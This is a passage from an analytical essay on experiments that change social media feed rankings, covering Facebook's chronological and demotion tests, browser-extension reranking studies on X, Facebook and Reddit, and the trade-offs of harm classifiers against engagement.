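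A higher share of bad content doesn't always mean that people see more of it. In Twitter's long-running chronological group, the share of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher, but users saw 38% fewer tweets, so they saw about a third fewer abusive ones. If Facebook impressions fell by 20% along with time spent, users there still saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

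When people spend less time on one platform, they may also spend more on others. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. They spent less time on Meta's platforms, but some of them were presumably still watching recommended videos elsewhere.

It is tempting to treat the 20% as the price of giving up engagement ranking. But the chronological feed also dropped most of the normal feed's quality signals and other rules. Two of the experiments above can be set side by side to see what is missing:

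| | With quality signals | Without most quality signals |
|---|---|---|
| With engagement predictions | Facebook's normal feed | The two-year holdout |
| Without engagement predictions | Neither experiment | Roughly, the chronological feed |

Removing only the quality signals raised impressions by 0.4% in the first month. The large fall in time on the chronological feed therefore probably came from losing the engagement predictions, and the rise in untrustworthy content probably came from losing the quality signals. An experiment in the empty cell, a feed that ranks posts by quality without predicting what people will click on, would test this directly by measuring how much time people spend on it.

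The normal feed also changed during the study. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that several days after the election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. This made the normal feed more trustworthy than usual for part of the study, so the comparison may exaggerate how much worse the chronological feed was.

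Participants' friends still had the ranked feed, which affected what they saw and passed on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the study therefore can't show whether ranking affects attitudes by changing what people write. The diversity experiments couldn't show this either. Meta also helped shape the research questions and design. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's role had limited the researchers' independence.

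A narrower change tested in the same project, hiding all reshared posts from some Facebook users, had a better trade-off than the chronological feed. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so hiding reshares reduced time spent by about 5%. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that political content fell by nearly 20% and that people saw substantially less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less. The chronological feed had reduced time spent by about four times as much and increased untrustworthy content. Hiding reshares also reduced political news from reliable sources, and polarisation again did not change measurably.

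In September 2026, Adam Mosseri said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed, a much larger drop than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram that a published experiment measured in 2020. Both figures could be right, because likes and comments can fall more than time spent, and Instagram may depend more on its ranking now. Still, Mosseri's figure is a company statement rather than a published experimental result.

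### Posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments of 2020 come closest to a direct test of what a platform loses by demoting harmful posts. The company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and found that they were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. It then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts that the model predicted users would consider bad.

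In the early tests, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion that covered a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. Roose and colleagues learned of the results from an internal summary. A company spokesman told them that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

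The pattern resembles the offline examples with a harm penalty, in which moving a harmful post down one place reduced ranking quality a little and removing it reduced ranking quality a lot. The comparison can't go further because the size of the fall in sessions and the reduction in harmful views aren't public. "No fall" could also mean a loss too small for the test to detect.

The length of the tests isn't public either. If the strong version ran for only a few weeks, the fall in sessions might have reversed with more time, as YouTube's fall in watch time did. Facebook changed its approach because of the early loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether sessions would have recovered.

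### Political posts without predicted comments and shares

Facebook has also reduced how much political posts gain from provoking a reaction. Suppose a ranking used the MSI points as weights. An inflammatory post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a significant comment would score 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. A calmer post with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a significant comment would score 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.36. If the system ignores comments, the scores become 0.1 and 0.3, and the calmer post ranks higher. No one has to judge whether either post is harmful, but the system must classify both as political.

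Facebook began with "downstream MSI", a prediction of how much people would comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that giving this prediction less weight reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, he did not want to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

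An undated internal Facebook document proposed removing one part of the prediction, downstream shares, for all content, because the company's classifier missed much of the civic content in many "at-risk" countries. The plan was to measure the effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, and also on sessions and MSI.

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook went further with tests to reduce political content, which Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds*. According to their later updates, by August 2021 the company was giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to predicted negative feedback. It applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. People in the tests reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable, but the updates give no figures for engagement or retention.

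In January 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* described internal Facebook documents that give more detail. The company had entirely removed the two predictions from the ranking of civic posts, and use of the platform fell, according to Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, which quotes and summarises the newspaper's report. Facebook accepted that loss, so a fall in use doesn't always lead it to drop a change. The accounts of the report don't include a figure for the loss.

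In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board told Facebook staff to take a harsher approach and demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible, according to an extract on Election Law Blog. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through the company's fundraising tool fell. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that engagement for outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, and that Zuckerberg ended the programme by the end of June 2022.

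The harsher version applied to all political posts, although an internal presentation had warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting and were bothered mainly by divisiveness and misinformation. Political posts fell from 6% of views around the 2020 election to under 3%, as Social Media Today reports, but the share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

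These changes also hurt publishers. Facebook had warned in 2021 that publishers might lose traffic, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news did become less visible. Measures of users' time or sessions don't include this loss of visibility.

Meta changed course again in January 2025. Since then, people who want less political content on Facebook have had to turn off the default setting. In its announcements, Meta again gave no measurement of the effect on use.

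Other tests have used more targeted signals. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether the user was likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it added a prediction of whether the user would dislike a post, based partly on how often people clicked to hide posts. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Both results come from leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and neither is accompanied by a figure for time or sessions.

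### Do quality signals pay for themselves?

Participants in the 2024 workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality signal increase retention in the long run. If so, a platform that waits long enough might lose nothing by reducing harm. The public evidence for this belief comes mainly from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's two-year holdout. In the holdout, the signals against clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements) mattered most.

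Demoting clickbait and ad farms plausibly helps retention, because clickbait doesn't deliver what it promises, ad farms waste visitors' time, and users often regret clicking on either. Extremist and polarising posts can satisfy their audience, however, and someone who enjoys a video attacking the other side may come back the next day for more. Platforms also use quality signals because advertisers and regulators may object to such content, so a platform's decision to demote it is weak evidence that doing so helps retention.

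The results look less favourable in tests on content closer to polarisation. Strong demotion of "bad for the world" posts reduced sessions, and ranking political posts without predicted comments and shares reduced use. The weaker demotion caused no measurable loss, but there is no public evidence of a gain. None of these tests has a two-year follow-up, so a later recovery remains possible.

In December 2019, YouTube said its changes had cut US watch time of borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, by an average of 70%. This counts only watch time that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It is YouTube's main figure for borderline content, and it measures the benefit of the changes. It doesn't show whether total watch time fell or how many viewers found the videos in other ways.

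Neither company publications nor leaks give a fair sample of the experiments that platforms have run. Companies have a reason to publicise tests in which safety and business interests agree, while employees and journalists are more likely to publicise tests in which they conflict. Several of Cunningham's co-authors work for platforms and so have knowledge that outsiders lack, but readers can't check what participants said about unpublished tests. Even an official description of holdouts may concern a different kind of test. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company delays action against a small sample of rule-breaking content for up to seven days. That can show how enforcement affects the spread of the content in that week, but not whether users are still on the platform two years later.

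The most detailed recent disclosure is *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta staff. The researchers asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether users would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was "worth your time" made no difference.

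The team then trained a second model to predict the answer for any user and video. The ranking gave a video a bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and a penalty if it was below 38%. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and reported content fell by 1.36%. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues had found no clear public evidence that ranking by such surveys helps retention, so this test adds new evidence.

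The gain is small, though, at about three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the true figure could be close to zero. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run effects, and their results table covers only the statistically significant changes. The survey question also measures whether people would return, whatever their reason. A committed partisan could truthfully answer "very likely" about a hostile video, and the system would then recommend more like it. The fall in reports suggests that the change removed some things people disliked, which may or may not include extremist content.

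Demoting extremist content, narrowly defined, may cause a platform little direct loss even if it never brings an offsetting gain. Extremist channels received 0.5% of all views in the 2020 YouTube browsing data described earlier, so that is the share YouTube would lose if all those views disappeared and people watched nothing instead. The loss could be larger if the few people who watch such channels most left YouTube altogether. Political posts made up about 6% of views on Facebook in 2020, so a platform could lose much more by demoting polarising content.

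## What happened when outside researchers reranked real feeds?

Academics can test a ranking without a platform's permission if volunteers let them change their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X for ten days with a browser extension (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues then used an extension to compare five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-month study (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Both teams measured losses in time spent and in actions such as likes, and Stray's team also asked people about their experience. Neither team reports nDCG, which would have required relevance scores that platforms don't usually show to outsiders.

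### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's server. The extension intercepts the reply before the posts appear and sends them to the researchers' server. That server scores and reorders the posts, then returns them to the page, which displays them as if they had come straight from X. In a preprint of the X study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the batches usually contained 35 posts, and the process added about three seconds when a feed first loaded. The control group had the same delay, so the delay can't explain a difference between the groups. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

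The method works only in a desktop browser. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some may have done most of their scrolling on a phone, where they saw the platform's normal feed. An extension can reorder or remove posts that the platform has already chosen, but it can add only posts that the researchers have collected elsewhere.

As in the diversity experiments, other people's feeds and creators' incentives also stay the same. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that all these limits made the challenge's effects smaller than a platform's would be. That seems likely for phones. It is less certain for creators, who might write more constructive posts but might also learn to fool the software that detects them.

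### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". They looked for eight signs:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with opponents
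- a biased view of politicised facts

One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then checked each for the eight signs. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw and 10.6% of everything they saw.

The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved each hostile post down by ten times its position times its number of signs, so a post in third place with five signs would drop 150 places. Since the median participant viewed 94 posts a day, many people would never have reached it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they "didn't remove anything". The posts did stay in the feed, but views of them fell by 91%, which made the demotion close to removal for most readers.

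In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts at random positions, about one for every 30 posts. The added posts came from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. The extension changed no feeds in the first three days, so the changes lasted a week. The table's figures for warmth and emotions are differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

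| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in views of hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
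| Minutes a day on X, changed feed against control | 42.2 against 46.8 | 41.3 against 44.4 |
| Visits a day, changed feed against control | 1.49 against 1.53 | 1.53 against 1.65 |
| Share of viewed posts liked, changed feed against control | 4.2% against 5.0% | 5.5% against 4.5% |

Adding and demoting hostile posts had opposite effects, which is good evidence that these posts affect how people feel about their opponents. There is little evidence on how the effect varies with the amount of exposure. Demoting posts changed exposure about four times as much as adding them did, yet warmth changed by about the same amount. The added posts may have had unusually strong effects, since the researchers drew them from the 100 eligible posts with the most signs of hostility. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the effects in the two experiments could be very different.

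Participants answered the final survey the day after the study, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were significant in questions asked inside the feed but not in the final survey, which asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week. Calmness and excitement didn't change measurably at any point.

None of the differences in engagement in the preprint was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect was probably small. The figures don't support that conclusion very well. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 10% less time on X than their control group, about the same percentage as Instagram lost with a chronological feed in 2020. A loss of that size would matter a lot to X, and an experiment with 727 people could easily fail to detect it. But people shown more hostile posts also spent 7%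 less time on X than their control group, so both differences could be due to chance.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the published version, says that people with the cleaner feed did spend less time on X and gave fewer likes. This may reflect a different analysis rather than different behaviour. The data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) include both total likes and the share of viewed posts that people liked. If people view fewer posts, total likes can fall while that share barely changes.

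The number of visits is an especially weak measure of retention here. The researchers paid participants $20, told them to use X every day and emailed them a daily reminder, so even someone who found the changed feed dull had a reason to keep opening it.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for new rankings, picked three entries and added two of their own. All five used software to find posts that might improve relations between Democrats and Republicans or inform people better.

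| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Ordered posts and comments by constructive qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also counted hostile qualities against a post |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with posts that contradict political stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
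| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets, making up at most 15% of a user's daily posts |

The two Uprank rankings use Perspective, the moderation software mentioned earlier, which Google's Jigsaw unit makes. Jigsaw also helped to pay for these two arms of the experiment. Uprank Bridging averages six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also demotes hostile posts uses this formula:

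score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Here "manipulation" combines fearmongering, stereotyping and blaming other groups, while "toxicity" includes insults and threats. Neither formula contains a term for relevance, so a dull but compassionate post ranks above a fascinating one that has none of the qualities the formulas reward. The extension applied the formula to the first 45 or 50 posts and left advertisements and posts without text in place.

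On average, these two rankings moved a post by about 30% of the length of the list, compared with about 33% for a random shuffle, so little of the platforms' own order remained within the first 50 posts. The effect on nDCG would depend on how much the relevance scores varied. A random order of 50 posts would have an average nDCG of about 0.93 if the scores fell evenly from 0.9 to 0.4, and about 0.83 if they fell evenly from 1 to 0. An nDCG floor of 0.90 could therefore allow a near-random order when the platform has already filled the list with fairly relevant posts.

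#### Who took part, and for how long

Recruiting cost over $400,000. More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first questionnaire and kept the extension for at least a week. Of these participants, 62% identified as Democrats or leaned Democratic, a somewhat higher share than in the country as a whole. Each ranking had about 1,300 to 1,450 users, and the control group had about 2,700.

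Many then dropped out. Just before the November 2024 election, 5,700 people answered the second survey, and 3,739 answered the last one in January, about 40% of the sample. Stray and colleagues had planned for up to 80%. People left the control and treatment groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the differences between them. But the people who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

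The study lasted six months, from September to February, but the treatments ran for less time than that before each survey. The two Uprank rankings began on 6 September. The others began a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Those Facebook feeds had been reranked for only about one or two weeks when participants answered the pre-election survey, and for about three months by the January survey.

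#### Effects on polarisation

The main measure of affective polarisation combined feeling thermometers with questions about being friends with supporters of each party. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.051. The next table gives changes in polarisation and experience in standard deviations, and changes in time in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

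| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
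| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankings individually had a significant effect on polarisation, although all five estimates were in the same direction. The experiment was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another. Demoting hostile posts may well have helped, as in Piccardi's experiment, but the two Uprank results are not statistically distinguishable. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the bridging idea described earlier, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and the largest drop in time spent on X. Inaccurate guesses by the language model about what each side would value may explain these results, since the researchers did not systematically check those guesses.

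On the thermometers, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, roughly 4% of the average gap of about 40 points. This reduction is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. The combined measure is therefore firmer evidence than the 1.5-point reduction in the paper's abstract.

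Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi's 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's is the change in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include cooling towards one's own party, which accounts for about half of the change. Someone who comes to dislike both parties equally counts as less polarised on the combined measure, which may not be what most people want from a better feed.

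The researchers had also named ten primary outcomes in advance, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The pooled result for polarisation has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not meet the 0.005 threshold required by a strict correction for ten outcomes. A small reduction is still plausible, since Piccardi's experiment and Levy's earlier one with news outlets also found small reductions.

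Among people who had not used X before the changes began, the estimated reduction was only 0.015 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. X users may have driven much of the effect, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the group without prior X use is smaller and its estimate is less precise.

People in the treatment groups became slightly more trusting of others in general. The treatments had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, well-being, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even adding news to people's feeds did not measurably improve their ability to tell real headlines from false ones.

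### Did the changes sacrifice engagement?

The paper's full title refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Participants spent only a few minutes a day on these sites in the browser, so a change of a fraction of a minute a day is larger relative to their use than it looks. The averages below and the estimated effects both include people who didn't use a given platform.

| Platform | Average minutes a day | Change in minutes | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change |
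|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.5 | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.11 | −7% |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +0.17 to +0.47 | +11% |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.05 | −11% |

On these figures, the title is wrong about Facebook and Reddit. Facebook's 7% loss is larger than the 5% it lost by hiding reshared posts in 2020, although the 2020 experiment measured people's use more completely. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that bridging content can help "without necessarily conflicting" with a business built on engagement. The rise in time on one platform is enough to support this claim, if the rise is real.

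The paper also reports a combined fall of 0.19 minutes across all three platforms, about 2% of total time, with a confidence interval from −0.40 to +0.03. This figure is hard to interpret because the three separate changes add up to −0.24. For Challenging Stereotypes, the separate changes add up to a loss of 0.25 minutes, but the combined column shows a gain of 0.06. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

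A more serious problem is that the headline changes in time may not describe all five rankings. They are almost identical, to three decimal places, to the results that another table gives for the two Uprank rankings alone. The changes in total likes, shares and other actions match as well. A simple average of the five rankings is noticeably different:

| Platform | Headline change | Two Uprank rankings | Simple average of all five |
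|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.368 | −0.369 | −0.288 |
| X | +0.319 | +0.319 | +0.133 |
| Reddit | −0.195 | −0.195 | −0.116 |

A proper pooled estimate can differ from the simple average because the rankings ran for different lengths of time. But such a close match on every platform is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the most natural explanation is an error in one of the tables. With the simple averages, Facebook loses about 5%, Reddit loses about 6% and X gains about 4%.

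The abstract, the main text and the size of the listed averages all indicate that the losses are in minutes a day. But the captions of two further tables describe similar figures as minutes "per baseline hour", which would make the losses much smaller.

The losses from the two Uprank rankings were surprisingly small given how thoroughly they rearranged the feed. Piccardi's demotion was similar in that X still chose the rest of the feed. Much of a platform's ability to keep people's attention may come from selecting good candidates out of millions, and less from how it orders the first 50. Participants may also have scrolled past posts that bored them, which is easy in a desktop browser.

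#### A slightly worse experience

Reranking can worsen users' experience as well as reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen anything that affected them negatively or seemed bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.062).

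The estimated fall in user experience is larger than the improvement in polarisation. The statistical evidence for it is also stronger, since it would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes. The fall came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News had the largest estimated improvement in polarisation and also the largest estimated fall in user experience.

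One possible reason is that news is often unpleasant, especially in an election season. Stray and colleagues also suggest these rankings may have removed posts people valued, but this can't explain the result for Add News, which removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post adds that the team had no real chance to test its rankings on users and improve them first. A platform would normally do that, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

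Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best overall record. It reduced polarisation, increased time on X and had no significant effect on user experience. But people spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 12% less on Reddit.

### Could X have had both?

Stray and colleagues infer from the rise in time spent on X that not every platform is on the "Pareto frontier" of business and social benefit, where neither can be increased without reducing the other. If X is not on it, X could reduce polarisation and also keep people on the site for longer.

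The ranking that demoted toxic posts is the best evidence for this, since time on X rose by about 16% and polarisation fell. But the experiment changed all three platforms at once for each person, so neither result can be credited to the change on X alone. If the new ranking made Facebook duller, people might have spent more time on X instead, and X would gain nothing by adopting the ranking on its own.

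This may have happened. Among participants who hadn't used X beforehand, time on Facebook barely changed, falling by 0.02 minutes a day. Most of the lost time on Facebook therefore seems to come from people who used both sites. Diverse Approval shows the reverse pattern, with a large fall on X and a slight, non-significant rise on Facebook.

Chance differences between the groups could also have contributed. Before any feed changed, the treatment groups spent more time on Facebook than the control group (11.4 minutes a day against 10.4) and less on X (5.6 against 6.5). These averages are higher than the ones above because they leave out many non-users. The analysis compares each person's later use with their own earlier use. If an unusual fortnight caused part of a gap, that part would have closed without any intervention and appeared in the results as less time on Facebook or more on X. This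 can't explain the fall on Reddit, where the treatment groups started slightly lower.

X's published ranking predicts likes, replies and other actions on all devices, and its revenue depends on advertisements, so X isn't trying to maximise minutes in a desktop browser either. Total actions on X did rise in the experiment, by 0.41 a day on the headline figures, which supports the researchers' interpretation. I think X's ranking could plausibly be improved on both counts, but showing this would require an experiment that changes X alone and includes its mobile app.

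### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment with a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. These people spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement.

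This result is less favourable to platforms than the increase in time spent on X, but the interventions differed. Hiding a post removes something that might have made the user curious, without replacing it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic kept every post and moved constructive ones to the top. Neither experiment compared the two approaches directly on the same platform, so it is unclear whether this difference explains the results. X's algorithm and users also changed considerably between the two studies.

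### X's algorithm against a chronological feed

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues studied X's algorithm as a whole rather than changing how it ranked posts. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) reports that they were more likely to maintain or increase their use of X.

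Recommended posts also had about five times as many likes as the others. Those counts include likes from all users, so the difference mostly shows that the algorithm selects popular posts, not that participants liked more of what they saw.

The political effects were mainly on opinions. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, summarises the changes among people who switched to the algorithm:

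| Outcome | Change after switching to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration | Up 4.7 percentage points |
| Viewing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively | Down 7.4 points |
| Right-leaning posts as a share of the feed | Up 2.9 points |

The algorithm also showed more posts by political activists and fewer by traditional news organisations. Affective polarisation did not change measurably, so a study that measured only hostility would have missed the effects on opinions.

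Switching in the other direction, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no comparable effect on opinions. While using the algorithm, people had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after turning it off. This is a reason for caution about the chronological feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which also found no effect on political attitudes. Those experiments turned the algorithm off for three months, but participants still saw posts from accounts they followed, and years of recommendations may have influenced whom they followed.

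The result also fits Piccardi's. The algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in many ways, and some of the differences may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues reranked only the posts most likely to provoke hostility and found that hostility changed.

### Building the feed instead of altering it

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds that users can choose, so researchers there don't have to intercept feeds. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* describes an experiment that assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three custom feeds for two months around the 2024 election. The feeds ranked posts by engagement, by an algorithm the researchers call "diversified extremity", or chronologically.

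Northwestern University (2026) found that the diversified and chronological feeds both showed people less toxic and emotionally charged political content than the engagement feed, without worsening their overall experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a slight worsening, but the two studies used different comparisons. The Northwestern researchers built their own engagement feed, which may have been less enjoyable than one that a large company has refined for years. Bluesky users may also be unusually content with alternatives, because they chose a network that doesn't push them towards a single algorithm.

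Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. Unlike the volunteers with the extension, GreenEarth's users would choose a feed because they wanted it. That would make it easier to see whether people stay with such a feed, but harder to tell how it would affect people who didn't choose it.

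## Who decides what counts as harm and how much relevance to give up?

No calculation can show that a relevance floor of 0.95 is better than one of 0.90. The choice depends on how bad the harm is and how much a less relevant feed matters. In the earlier five-post example, a floor of 0.90 keeps the harmful post in last place, and a floor of 0.85 removes it. Removing it gives up half a unit of relevance for each unit of harmful exposure prevented. A designer who picks 0.90 has therefore valued a unit of harm in this list at less than half a unit of relevance, perhaps without noticing. That may be reasonable for a rude joke but not for a video that encourages self-harm. RankAid gave up much more relevance for simulated users in crisis than either floor would allow.

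Scoring harm requires another value judgement, and changing the harm labels alone made one effective rewiring algorithm useless. Users may not see how a company makes this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform can try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly served to support a decision Facebook had already made.

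A floor also protects viewers but not authors. Moving the first of the five posts to last place satisfies a floor of 0.95, but the post's author loses 61% of their exposure. The calculation leaves out that loss, even if the post was harmless and a classifier flagged it by mistake.

### How many harmless posts get demoted?

Such mistakes are common when harmful posts are rare. Suppose a classifier has a broad setting, which catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a narrow setting, which catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. The table applies both settings to 100,000 posts, using two rates of harmful posts taken from earlier sections, 0.5% (extremist channels' share of YouTube views) and 10.6% (hostile posts' share of what people saw on X).

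| Harmful share | Setting | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Harmless share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Broad | 450 | 4,975 | 92% |
| 0.5% | Narrow | 300 | 995 | 77% |
| 10.6% | Broad | 9,540 | 4,470 | 32% |
| 10.6% | Narrow | 6,360 | 894 | 12% |

When 0.5% of posts are harmful, the broad setting demotes 11 harmless posts for every harmful one. The narrow setting demotes about three, but it misses 40% of the harmful posts, while the broad setting misses 10%. Whoever chooses between them has to decide whether it is worse to demote harmless posts or to miss harmful ones.

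Real classifiers can do worse than this invented one. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether posts on X expressed values such as compassion or restraint, and compared its labels with those of five human raters on 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model correctly identified whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. These values are not harms, so the figures are only a rough guide. But if a harm classifier were right 81.2% of the time on both harmful and harmless posts, and 0.5% of posts were harmful, about 98% of the posts it flagged would be harmless.

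Some of the model's apparent error comes from disagreement among the raters, which a better model can't remove. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's ratings differed from the raters' average by 0.45, while a single rater differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

Errors also fall unevenly. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model for predicting survey answers performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics, and across users. Facebook's classifier for civic content missed much of it in many "at-risk" countries. An average can hide such gaps. Suppose one group writes a tenth of all harmless posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of that group's harmless posts and 5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is only 5.5%, even though the group's harmless posts are twice as likely to be demoted by mistake.

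Political bias is harder to establish because unequal demotion doesn't prove it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that older and more conservative people may see more misinformation. If so, even a perfectly accurate misinformation classifier would change conservatives' feeds more than other people's. To test for bias, researchers need error rates for each side, which require labels that both sides accept. User reports are a poor substitute for these labels. A 2019 study found that some people on Twitter reported posts to help a cause, so a classifier trained on reports could learn the preferences of whichever side organises better.

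### Demoting lawful posts

European Commission officials argue that platforms should limit some recommendations even when every video is lawful and within the platform's own rules. In November 2026, they applied this argument to TikTok, saying that trends such as "what I eat in a day" can look harmless one video at a time but do damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable people (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove any videos.

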